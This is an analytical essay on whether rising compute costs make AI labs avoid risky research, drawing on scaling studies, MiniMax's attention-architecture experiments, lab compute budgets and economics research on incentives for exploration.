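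In one study, researchers trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, which read text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gave the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold. The researchers also trained a "retro" transformer without several later refinements, such as newer activation functions and position encodings. Its curve had almost the same slope as the modern version's, so the combined benefit of those refinements was about the same at every size they tested.

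The second gain that grew with scale was Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a different balance, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in that earlier work. The two recommendations work about equally well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their results diverge at larger scales. Researchers can therefore fit a curve carefully to small runs and still draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

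At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the better balance, compared with a 2.6-fold gain from all the scale-independent improvements they counted. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The researchers extrapolated from tiny models to runs about a million times larger than their smallest, so a slight error in a slope can change the estimates greatly. Also, nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. But the two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

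The transformer's history partly supports Sutskever. Its gain was already large in small models, so a researcher with little compute could see that it was promising, though not how promising. Ideas that start with no advantage are most at risk of being rejected. Suppose a new architecture is 20% less efficient than the standard one in a small test, but its relative efficiency rises by half with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be 1.2 times as efficient with ten times the compute and about six times as efficient with 100,000 times. A lab that ran only the small test would reject it. Even if the lab also tested with ten times the compute, it would have to notice that the new architecture's loss had gone from 1.1% worse to 0.9% better, and then believe that the trend would continue through another 10,000-fold increase in compute.

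Gundlach and colleagues consider it possible that some methods hurt small models but help large ones, though they did not find one. Their experiments can't show how many such methods labs have missed. Still, small tests are biased against these methods because they make small models worse.

Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined seven years of public training recipes with seven years of public datasets. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 were worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, and model improvements only 3.7. But carefully filtered text greatly helps a small model, which has little capacity, while a large model can learn from almost anything and may suffer if filtering leaves too little text. Many of the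 model improvements were valuable because they kept large runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows in runs too small to have that problem. A lab that ranked its ideas by such tests would put too much effort into data filtering and too little into architecture, even if nobody there was afraid of risk.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax has documented what happened when it acted on good results from small test runs. The results concerned attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Full attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. MiniMax wanted models that could handle a million tokens, and its researchers had developed lightning attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to length.

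In the tests reported in *MiniMax-01*, models that used only lightning attention matched the others on most tasks but were bad at finding a specific fact in a long text. MiniMax therefore tried a hybrid with one layer of full attention for every seven of lightning attention. With 3 billion parameters, this hybrid scored 98 on a test of this skill. A rival hybrid based on a sliding window, in which most layers see only nearby tokens, scored 58 at best. MiniMax then trained two mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The lightning hybrid did better than full attention on most benchmarks, and MiniMax chose it for its final run, with 456 billion parameters.

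The fitted curves also predict a lower loss for the hybrid than for full attention. The gap is 6% at one unit of compute, as *MiniMax-01* measures it, and 3% at 10,000 units. To save compute, MiniMax had used the same learning rate for every size and architecture, a practice that Yang and colleagues had found unreliable, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

MiniMax also used lightning attention in a later model, M1, but M2, which it released in October 2025, had full attention in every layer. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote that the earlier small hybrids had looked just as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid showed clear deficits in complex multi-step reasoning.

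The benchmark scores in *MiniMax-01* suggest why nobody noticed the weakness in hard reasoning earlier. In the trillion-token comparison, the full-attention model solved 4.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and the hybrid solved 6.8%. Scores this low can't reveal much about such a weakness, because neither model had much reasoning ability to lose. The loss also reveals little, because it averages over all tokens and few of them depend on a long chain of inference.

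MiniMax responded by developing proxy metrics, cheaper measurements meant to track the missing ability, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun remained doubtful, writing that "you never really know what's going to happen until you scale up." Nobody had checked whether the proxies would still track real performance at an even larger scale, and other weaknesses might remain. Harder tasks also require more compute to produce a statistically reliable result. Different architectures respond differently to data, so a change in the training data could reverse an earlier result.

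For M2, MiniMax also tried sliding windows again. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that it continued the pretraining of existing models for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, with several arrangements of windowed and full attention. The results depended on the length of the text:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
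| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A lab that had stopped testing at 32,000 tokens would have concluded that the cheaper design performed just as well. After further training for practical tasks, the hybrid did better on some shorter tasks but worse on several that involved long programming or research sessions, which M2 was mainly meant for.

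MiniMax based the decision on software as well as quality. Software for full attention was more mature, and MiniMax had not yet solved problems such as storing lightning attention's running summary at low precision and reusing earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text. Part of the work of adopting a new architecture is rebuilding the tools around it, which a test of model quality doesn't measure.

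The failure of the sliding windows may not generalize. According to Sun, important attention patterns form early in pretraining and later training can hardly change them, so converting an existing model may work much worse than training a windowed one from the start. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes hybrids that matched or beat full attention with the help of "attention sinks", which let the model give every token little weight when none is relevant. Sun had denied that attention sinks were the problem in MiniMax's trials.

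MiniMax kept working on attention that needs less compute. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-wrote, describes a design in which a small added component scores blocks of earlier text and the main mechanism reads only the 16 most relevant. Unlike a sliding window, this design can reach any part of the text. The team trained models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion active, on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves for full and sparse attention were nearly identical, and the sparse model scored 77.5 on 32,000-token retrieval, against 75.0 for full attention. With a million tokens of text, the sparse design needed 28 times less compute for attention. MiniMax used it in its next model, M3.

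Multiplying active parameters by training tokens gives a rough estimate of the compute this certainty required. For M2, MiniMax had tested a less drastic change, splitting its experts into smaller ones, in runs that used about 0.35% as much compute as M2's pretraining. Each 3-trillion-token run in the attention comparison used about 6%, or 18 times as much as a run in the earlier test. A lab can do many runs of the smaller kind but few of the larger, so changes to the core of the architecture have to compete for those few runs even when the lab is keen to make them.

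MiniMax's case is therefore poor evidence that rising costs make labs avoid risk. The company took a large architectural risk, withdrew after finding a defect, and then took another risk with a better test. But the case does show that a lab can return to a familiar design because the available tests are uninformative, and an outsider could easily mistake that for risk aversion.

### Automated research and the price of a large test

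AI agents are changing the early steps of this process much faster than the later ones. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At MiniMax, researchers define an experiment, and a system built on M2.7 reads the logs, diagnoses problems, fixes code and adjusts settings. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* cites MiniMax's estimate that this system handles 30% to 50% of the company's daily work on reinforcement learning.

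If agents make ideas and code nearly free, computing for tests becomes the main cost of research. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a model able to write far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive, because other bottlenecks remain. For example, if a project takes 50 days of coding and 50 days of waiting for test runs, agents that code 100 times faster shorten it from 100 days to 50.5. Even faster coding could save at most another half day.

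In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described the opposing view. In that view, once agents are even slightly better than all humans at AI research, a company could run hundreds of thousands of them in parallel, and their numbers alone would overcome every other bottleneck. O'Neill thought the outcome would depend on how far today's methods are from the best possible ones. If better methods are plentiful and easy to recognize in small runs, fast researchers could find many of them without more computing power.

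Whether it helps to have agents produce and test many more ideas depends on the kind of errors in small tests. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 1% are good, and a cheap test passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Then 8 good ideas and 198 bad ones pass, and a lab would need about 26 large tests to find each good one. Producing ten times as many ideas of the same quality would require ten times as many large tests, and the same share would succeed. If the errors are random, agents can improve that share by repeating the small test with new starting points, better tuning and different data. About 5 good ideas and 8 bad ones would pass all three of three independent tests, so nearly two in five large tests would succeed. Repeating the test doesn't help if the effect doesn't appear in small models, because the same error occurs every time.

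Automation should therefore speed up some kinds of research far more than others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and measuring the results. Better data may still offer large gains, although some could fade in bigger models. Architectural changes whose benefits grow with scale are harder to find this way. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on computing would slow both the discovery and the use of such changes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both the possibility that most software progress comes from better data and the possibility that much of it comes from scaling up a few scale-dependent innovations. Automation could go further without more computing if the first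 is true than if the second is.

Agents could still make architectural exploration cheaper by building the specialized software that new forms of attention lacked when MiniMax designed M2. That would remove one reason to stay with full attention. But more untried architectures would then reach the stage where a lab can compare them only by training each on several trillion tokens, and the lab would have to decide which of those runs to pay for.

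## How labs divide computing between experiments and final runs

How many large tests a lab can pay for depends partly on what remains of its research compute after the final runs. For the three developers with usable figures, most of it remains. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models:

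| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

OpenAI's totals come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

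### How the estimates work

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of the number of arithmetic operations in each run. They converted operations to dollars as follows:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu used a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million. The cost would range from $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 an hour to $5.6 million at 15% utilization and $3 an hour.

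Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. The analysis is unclear about how much less. Its main text assumes a utilization of 5% to 20%, but its appendix assumes 1% to 10%, which would make each operation two to five times as expensive as under the main text's assumption.

Denain and Wu repeated the whole calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they applied the same price and utilization to all of a company's models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in the price therefore doesn't average out over several models.

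A lab pays for a run months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. This adjustment doesn't correct for the longer delay between an experiment and the final run it prepares for, which matters when budgets grow quickly. Suppose a lab spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs this year, and twice as much on both next year. Final runs take 10% of the budget in each year. But if this year's experiments all prepare for next year's final runs, those runs make up $20 million of the $110 million spent developing the models, or 18%.

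The estimate for OpenAI depends on two uncertain numbers. Epoch AI started from reports that the company had spent $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on "research" compute, a cost it was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending and a total of $5 billion. If it was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it.

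The other uncertain number is the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give about $400 million, which is most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. If all three numbers were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would have used about a quarter of research compute.

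MiniMax's share is even less certain, because much of it comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure understates the share for the other models, because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. The total is also in doubt, because a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave nothing of the twelve-month total for the last quarter of 2024. If the shorter period is correct, the twelve-month total is higher and the final-run share lower. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower too.

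These figures are all shares of spending. Final runs' share of the actual computation may be higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else 15%, a lab that spent 10% of its money on final runs would use 18% of its arithmetic operations on them.

These errors could easily double a share or halve it. They are unlikely to turn a minority into a majority.

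### Why a small share counts against the simplest hypothesis

OpenAI's 2024 budget doesn't fit the simplest form of the hypothesis, which is that final runs have become so expensive that labs can't afford to try much else. If OpenAI's final runs had cost twice as much and the budget had stayed the same, the money for everything else would have dropped 11%, from about $4.5 billion to $4 billion. A final run that failed completely would have wasted at most about a tenth of the year's research compute, although the delay might have cost the company more than the wasted compute.

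Final runs can still affect the rest of the budget by making convincing tests more expensive. MiniMax's largest attention tests each used about 6% of the final run's compute. At that ratio, one test for a $500 million run would cost about $30 million. A lab with $4.5 billion could afford about 150 such tests if it spent the money on nothing else, but most of that money has other uses.

The two Chinese companies offer a rough check on what experimental computing is used for. A lab at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while a follower can learn this from publications, from hired staff or by training on a leader's outputs. If experiments were mostly a search for new ideas, followers should need fewer of them and spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share on final runs, and according to Anthropic, it extracted more than 13 million exchanges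 from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that both companies still need to spend heavily on experiments despite learning from leaders. This may be because much of the spending goes toward getting known methods to work on a company's own data and hardware, or because followers explore more than their position suggests, as MiniMax did with lightning attention. Three companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

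### What the other 90% buys

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the OpenAI result under the heading "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments." "Experiments" is a broad label here, because Epoch AI calculated the figure by subtracting final runs from the total. The remainder includes test runs, generating synthetic data (text and worked solutions that one model produces to train another), smaller rehearsals of the next final run, training models that are never released, and basic research not aimed at a particular product. No published figure separates these.

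The omission matters because only part of the remainder is exploration. Here are two invented labs, each with $5 billion of research compute:

| Use of research compute | Cautious lab | Exploratory lab |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 10% | 10% |
| Rehearsals and tuning of the chosen recipe | 30% | 15% |
| Synthetic data | 25% | 15% |
| Comparisons of data mixtures | 15% | 10% |
| Unreleased versions of existing products | 17% | 10% |
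| Untried architectures and training methods | 3% | 40% |

Both labs use 90% of their research compute for work other than final runs, so Epoch AI's method would give them the same score. But the exploratory lab spends $2 billion on untried methods, while the cautious lab spends $150 million, enough for five tests at $30 million each. The cautious lab could move all of that money to rehearsals without changing its final-run share.

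The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. A rehearsal may include one risky change among twenty safe ones, and an unreleased model may be a risky attempt that failed or a routine upgrade that a better model superseded.

The shares also cover only one period for each company, so they can't show change over time. OpenAI's final-run share may well have fallen in 2025, when its research compute grew and its new flagship model needed a smaller run. But that could have happened whether its spending on untried methods grew or shrank.

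### Many products and one budget

Sutskever's point that large companies divide their compute among many projects also applies to these estimates. In their interview, Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that this money is split among several modalities (text, images, audio and video), and that much of the research goes into product features.

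The list of models behind the OpenAI estimate partly supports him. In about a year OpenAI released GPT-4.5, two sizes of GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, several reasoning models, and variants for generating images, searching the web and operating a computer. Each needed its own data and tests. Even MiniMax, with less than a thirtieth of OpenAI's research compute, was developing both language models and a video generator that brought in about a third of its 2025 revenue.

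A company can also reverse the fragmentation by cutting projects. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report on OpenAI's accounts, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told all staff in 2025 to focus on improving the chatbot. Soon afterward OpenAI shelved several expensive side projects, including Sora. Outsiders can't tell whether the computing this freed went to new ideas or to more work on the chatbot. If it went to new ideas, exploration would have gained even though the company had fewer projects.

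### Waiting for a bigger data center

A lab may also favor experiments because it will soon have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Midrange estimates of the size and duration of GPT-4.5's final run imply that it took about 185 million chip-hours. The whole 2024 fleet could do that much work in 20 days, and the 2025 fleet in less than five. No lab can devote all its chips to one run, since they are in different places and many are serving customers, but the comparison shows how quickly the same run comes to need a much smaller share of a lab's computing power.

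A lab that expects its supply of chips to quadruple has reason to postpone its largest final run. A model trained today on most of the available chips would soon compete with one trained on four times as many. A finding about data or architecture keeps more of its value because the lab can use it in the bigger run too. The lab has already paid for its current chips and loses money if they stand idle, so it can use them for experiments while it waits.

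If this explains part of the 90%, the share reflects construction schedules more than willingness to take risks, and it should fall when a new data center opens and the lab starts a larger final run. Waiting also favors research that will be ready on time. A lab whose data center opens in nine months gains more from testing the training recipe it will probably use than from an architecture that needs two years of work. Competition limits how long a lab can wait, since customers may leave if it releases nothing while it builds.

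### What newer accounts add

Company accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain much larger sums, but they mostly don't separate experiments from final runs. The most useful split they provide is between research and serving customers. Epoch AI, relying on press reports for its Anthropic figures, estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing that year. At OpenAI it took almost three quarters in 2024, when serving users cost $1.8 billion, and about half in 2025. Research's share of computing can fall in this way even while its budget grows.

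The compute and infrastructure expenses reported from Anthropic's filing for a public share offering in October 2026 combine research with serving customers, so they don't show how much went to experiments or final runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing, reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

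Revenue doesn't reveal the split either. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. If it spent 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers, that cost $6.8 billion and left $3.1 billion of its computing budget for research. If it spent 25 cents, research had $5.6 billion. In *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that Anthropic's total computing cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew far faster than computing over that period, so the ratio would have fallen steeply even if research had kept a constant share of computing.

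OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, out of $34 billion in total, according to 财联社, but the research figure covers more than computing. Epoch AI's estimate of about $9 billion for research compute would be roughly half of it, with staff presumably making up much of the rest. Only broader totals are available for 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, and that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts, so it can rise because of spending on research, salaries or serving customers, or because of disappointing sales.

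These accounts don't establish how either company divides research compute between experiments and final runs, or how much of it goes to speculative work. The best estimate for OpenAI still covers 2024, when the company had less than a quarter of the computing power it had a year later.

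## How managers, careers and investors affect risk-taking

A company may be able to afford a gamble that few of its managers are willing to take. The behavioral economist Richard Thaler described an imaginary investment to 23 executives of a profitable print-media company, who each ran a separate division. The investment had an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million, for an average gain of $0.5 million. Only three of the 23 said they would accept. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many such investments he would want if their results were independent, and he wanted all of them. The company could expect to make $11.5 million from the 23 investments, with less than a 5% chance of losing money overall, according to Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, which retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*. The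 company would lose money only if fewer than eight of the investments succeeded.

The managers had good reasons to refuse. They explained that a success might earn them a bonus of up to three months' salary, but they would lose their jobs if the investment failed. If losing a job costs a manager a year's salary, an investment needs more than an 80% chance of success to be worth the personal risk. The chief executive had created this problem through the way he rewarded and punished his staff. Hindsight makes it worse, because a sensible decision can look foolish once the project has failed.

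This was a show of hands in one room, and the details vary between accounts. In the Outlook Business interview *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, Thaler says there were 22 managers. The story shows how a company can end up taking too little risk, but not how often that happens.

### When there are only a few bets

The chief executive could accept the risk because he had 23 investments. If he had put the same money into one investment 23 times as large, it would still make $11.5 million on average, but it would have a 50% chance of losing $23 million. With two independent investments of half that size, the chance of an overall loss would be 25%. Better bonuses would not remove this risk, because the company would have too few investments for the results to average out.

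A lab must make run-level changes during a large training run because it can't add them to a finished model. A frontier lab that does one or two final runs a year has too few for the successes and failures of these changes to average out, and the problem is worse if the runs share an architecture and a data pipeline. Averaging still works for changes that a lab can test cheaply. A research director with 150 tests to allocate can expect most to fail and judge the teams by the few that succeed.

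Investors can also spread risk across labs, which a single lab can't do. A fund with shares in five labs would lose little if one of them released a disappointing model, so it might want each lab to take more risk than its chief executive would like. The chief executive would then be in much the same position as Thaler's division heads.

Managers could become more cautious as training runs get more expensive, even in a company that can easily bear the loss. Hardly anyone outside a research team notices a failed $1 million test, but whoever approved a failed $500 million run has to explain it to the board. Thaler's story doesn't test this idea, because he offered the managers only one size of bet.

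### Paying people to explore

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how an employer should pay someone to explore. His worker has two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, p₁, or try a new method whose chance is uncertain. The new method looks worse at first, but one success with it would make it look better than the conventional one. The worker can also do nothing, which saves effort. Leaving pay and effort aside, the new method is worth trying first if its initial chance of success is at least

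p₁ − p₁d / (1 + d)

Here d is the amount by which the new method's chance of working would exceed p₁ after one success. If the conventional method works 50% of the time and the new one would have an 80% chance after a success, d is 0.3 and the new method needs an initial chance of only 38%. As with a test run, the advantage comes from being able to drop the method after a failure.

Suppose the initial chance is 40%, so the employer would like the worker to try the new method. Whether the worker agrees depends on the pay. The table gives the average number of bonuses the worker would earn under three invented schemes:

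| Scheme | New method first | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every success, no dismissal | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Bonus for every success, dismissal after an early failure | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Bonus only for success in the second period, no dismissal | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The threat of dismissal is enough to make the worker choose the conventional method. Paying only for later success makes the new method clearly more attractive, because an early failure costs the worker no pay and the worker can use what it reveals in the second period.

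In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. Someone who fails early and succeeds later should earn more than someone who succeeds early and fails later. The later reward matters because a worker who was safe regardless of results might do nothing. Prompt feedback also helps, as does a binding long-term commitment, because an employer may be tempted to fire someone for a failure it had said it would tolerate. The threat of dismissal has an ambiguous effect in the full model because it discourages both idleness and exploration.

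For executives, Manso suggests stock options that take a long time to vest, generous severance pay and some protection from being fired. Critics of corporate governance often object that these protect managers who perform badly. The critics may be right about a company that needs its managers to carry out a known plan efficiently, since Manso finds that ordinary performance pay suits that kind of work.

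### A test among biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested the theory on American life scientists, who can get funding on very different terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds specific projects, typically for three to five years, and its reviewers often want to see preliminary results first. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints scientists for five years, renews most appointments at least once, and keeps funding scientists for two years after ending their appointments. The paper confirmed that HHMI's first review is lenient. That review ended 15.5% of appointments, and a scientist's recent achievements hardly affected the outcome. The second review ended 28% of the remaining appointments and depended much more on results. These terms are close to the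 contract that Manso recommends.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH money. The researchers dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. By this estimate, HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, and they moved further from their earlier topics.

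The extra failures are important evidence that HHMI didn't merely pick more talented people, who should have had more successes but not more failures. The researchers couldn't rule out that the selection panels had recognized scientists who were about to take more risks anyway. HHMI's research budgets were also generous, and its scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. The study is therefore stronger evidence that secure, long-term funding changes what people work on than that it makes research more efficient.

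The HHMI scientists' output began to pull ahead only four to five years after their appointment. An AI lab that releases several models a year would have to tolerate a long wait for visible benefits, during which its rivals might release a dozen models.

### Large companies and listed companies

The usual explanation for corporate caution is company size. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, studied 23,927 American companies that obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They distinguished internal innovation, which improves a company's existing products, from external innovation, which creates new products or captures markets from other companies. This is similar to the distinction between exploitation and exploration, but not identical. For example, a lab that used a radically new architecture to improve its existing chatbot would be doing internal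 innovation, even if the research was risky.

Larger companies put more of their effort into internal work, but the differences were modest. In a 2008 survey, the correlation between a company's size and the share of its research spending aimed at areas where it had no revenue was −0.16, so size accounts for less than 3% of the variation. About a tenth of a typical company's patents were among the most cited tenth in their field, and that share was about one percentage point lower for a company with 370 employees than for one with 17. In the researchers' economic model, a company larger than 90% of the others paid 25% more for a major innovation than the median company.

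Their model explains these differences by what companies choose to invest in, without assuming that large companies are less capable. In the model, external innovation by established companies accounts for 54.5% of the growth from innovation, compared with 25.7% for new entrants. Large companies are, however, more likely to do basic research, because they can afford the fixed cost of a laboratory and can use the discoveries in many products. A frontier lab's data centers are a similar fixed cost, so the lab's size may help exploration as well as discourage it.

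Going public seems to have a larger effect than growing. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed a public offering with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing the same companies before and after going public would be misleading, because many go public just after a breakthrough that they are unlikely to repeat. The decision to withdraw might also reflect a company's prospects, so Bernstein used falls in the Nasdaq index in the two months after filing, which often lead companies to cancel an offering but have little to do with the quality of their research.

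By this method, going public reduced the novelty of a company's innovations by 40% over the following five years, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, put the decline at 50%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an article for Stanford's business school, Andrews (2013) adds that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies partly compensated by buying technology. In the five years after the offering, patents from acquisitions made up almost a third of their portfolios and were better than those they produced themselves.

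Bernstein found some evidence that managers become cautious because they worry about their careers. Novelty fell less in companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. There is similar evidence in a survey that Manso cites, in which most financial executives said they would give up a profitable project to avoid missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. But novelty may also have fallen because inventors who had just become rich lost interest, or because companies with new capital sensibly turned to selling what they had already invented.

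The companies in Bernstein's study moved toward more conventional research after going public, even though selling shares brings in money and doesn't make experiments more expensive. A lab that became more cautious after going public might therefore have done so even if the price of its training runs had stayed the same.

### What investors did when experiments became cheaper

The introduction of cloud computing comes closer to testing the effect of cost itself. Until 2006, an internet startup had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Then Amazon began renting out computing in small amounts, which made a first attempt much cheaper for some kinds of startup but hardly affected others. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared how venture capital investment changed in the two groups.

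In the sectors that benefited, the average first investment in a startup fell by 20%, and the number of initial investments that venture capitalists made each year nearly doubled. They didn't increase their follow-on investments to match, and they took fewer board seats, so they gave many startups a little money and abandoned most of them. The shift didn't come only from new funds with a different style, because investors active before 2006 changed their behavior too.

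After 2006, investors apparently began to fund more long shots in the sectors that benefited from cloud computing. Startups in those sectors failed more often, but the additional startups might simply have been worse. Ewens and colleagues therefore looked at how much a startup's valuation rose between its first and second investments, because good news can raise a long shot's value more. Suppose one startup has a 5% chance of being worth $100 million and another has a 50% chance of being worth $10 million. Each is worth $5 million on average. Good news that raised the first startup's chance to 20% would quadruple its value, whereas no news could more than double the second's. In the sectors that benefited, startups that received a second investment had valuation increases nearly 20% larger than comparable startups elsewhere. Their founders were also younger and less experienced.

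Cheaper experiments therefore led to more risk-taking, which fits the hypothesis that AI labs take fewer risks when experiments cost more. But cloud computing made only the first experiments cheaper. Startups that survived for at least three years raised as much money in total as before. Risk-taking depended on the cost of finding out whether an idea deserved a large investment, which in AI is closer to the cost of a test run than that of a final training run. Many AI ideas are still cheap to test, but MiniMax's attention tests suggest that architectures are an exception.

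Investment grew most in technologies whose early experiments were cheap and informative. Complex technologies, whose early experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share, which could happen even if nobody invested less in them. Similarly, if AI agents speed up research on training data more than research on architectures, architectural research could become a smaller part of a lab's work without anyone becoming more averse to risk.

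### The 70-20-10 rule

Managers who want to protect exploration sometimes set aside a fixed share of the budget for it. The best-known formula comes from *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (Nagji and Tuff, 2012), by two partners at the consulting firm Monitor Group. Some of the industrial, technology and consumer-goods companies they studied devoted about 70% of their innovation activity to improving existing products, 20% to neighboring areas and 10% to entirely new businesses. These companies did better than their peers, and investors typically paid 10% to 20% more for each dollar of their earnings. Google co-founder Larry Page has said that his company aims for the same split.

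The evidence behind the rule is weak. Nagji and Tuff report a correlation with share prices but don't say how many companies they studied. A company with a high share price can more easily afford speculative projects, so the high price may have come before the split. They also say that 70-20-10 is an average and won't suit every company. They considered 45-40-15 reasonable for a mid-stage technology company and 80-18-2 for a leading maker of consumer goods, and they suggest that a company that has fallen behind may want to take more risks.

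They also found that, among high-performing companies, the returns on innovation were roughly the reverse of the spending, with 70% coming from entirely new businesses and 10% from existing products. A dollar spent on new businesses would then have earned 49 times as much as a dollar spent on existing products. If the next dollar earned similar returns, 70-20-10 would be a terrible way to divide a budget, but the figures probably reflect mainly successful gambles, because companies whose gambles failed were less likely to be among the high performers.

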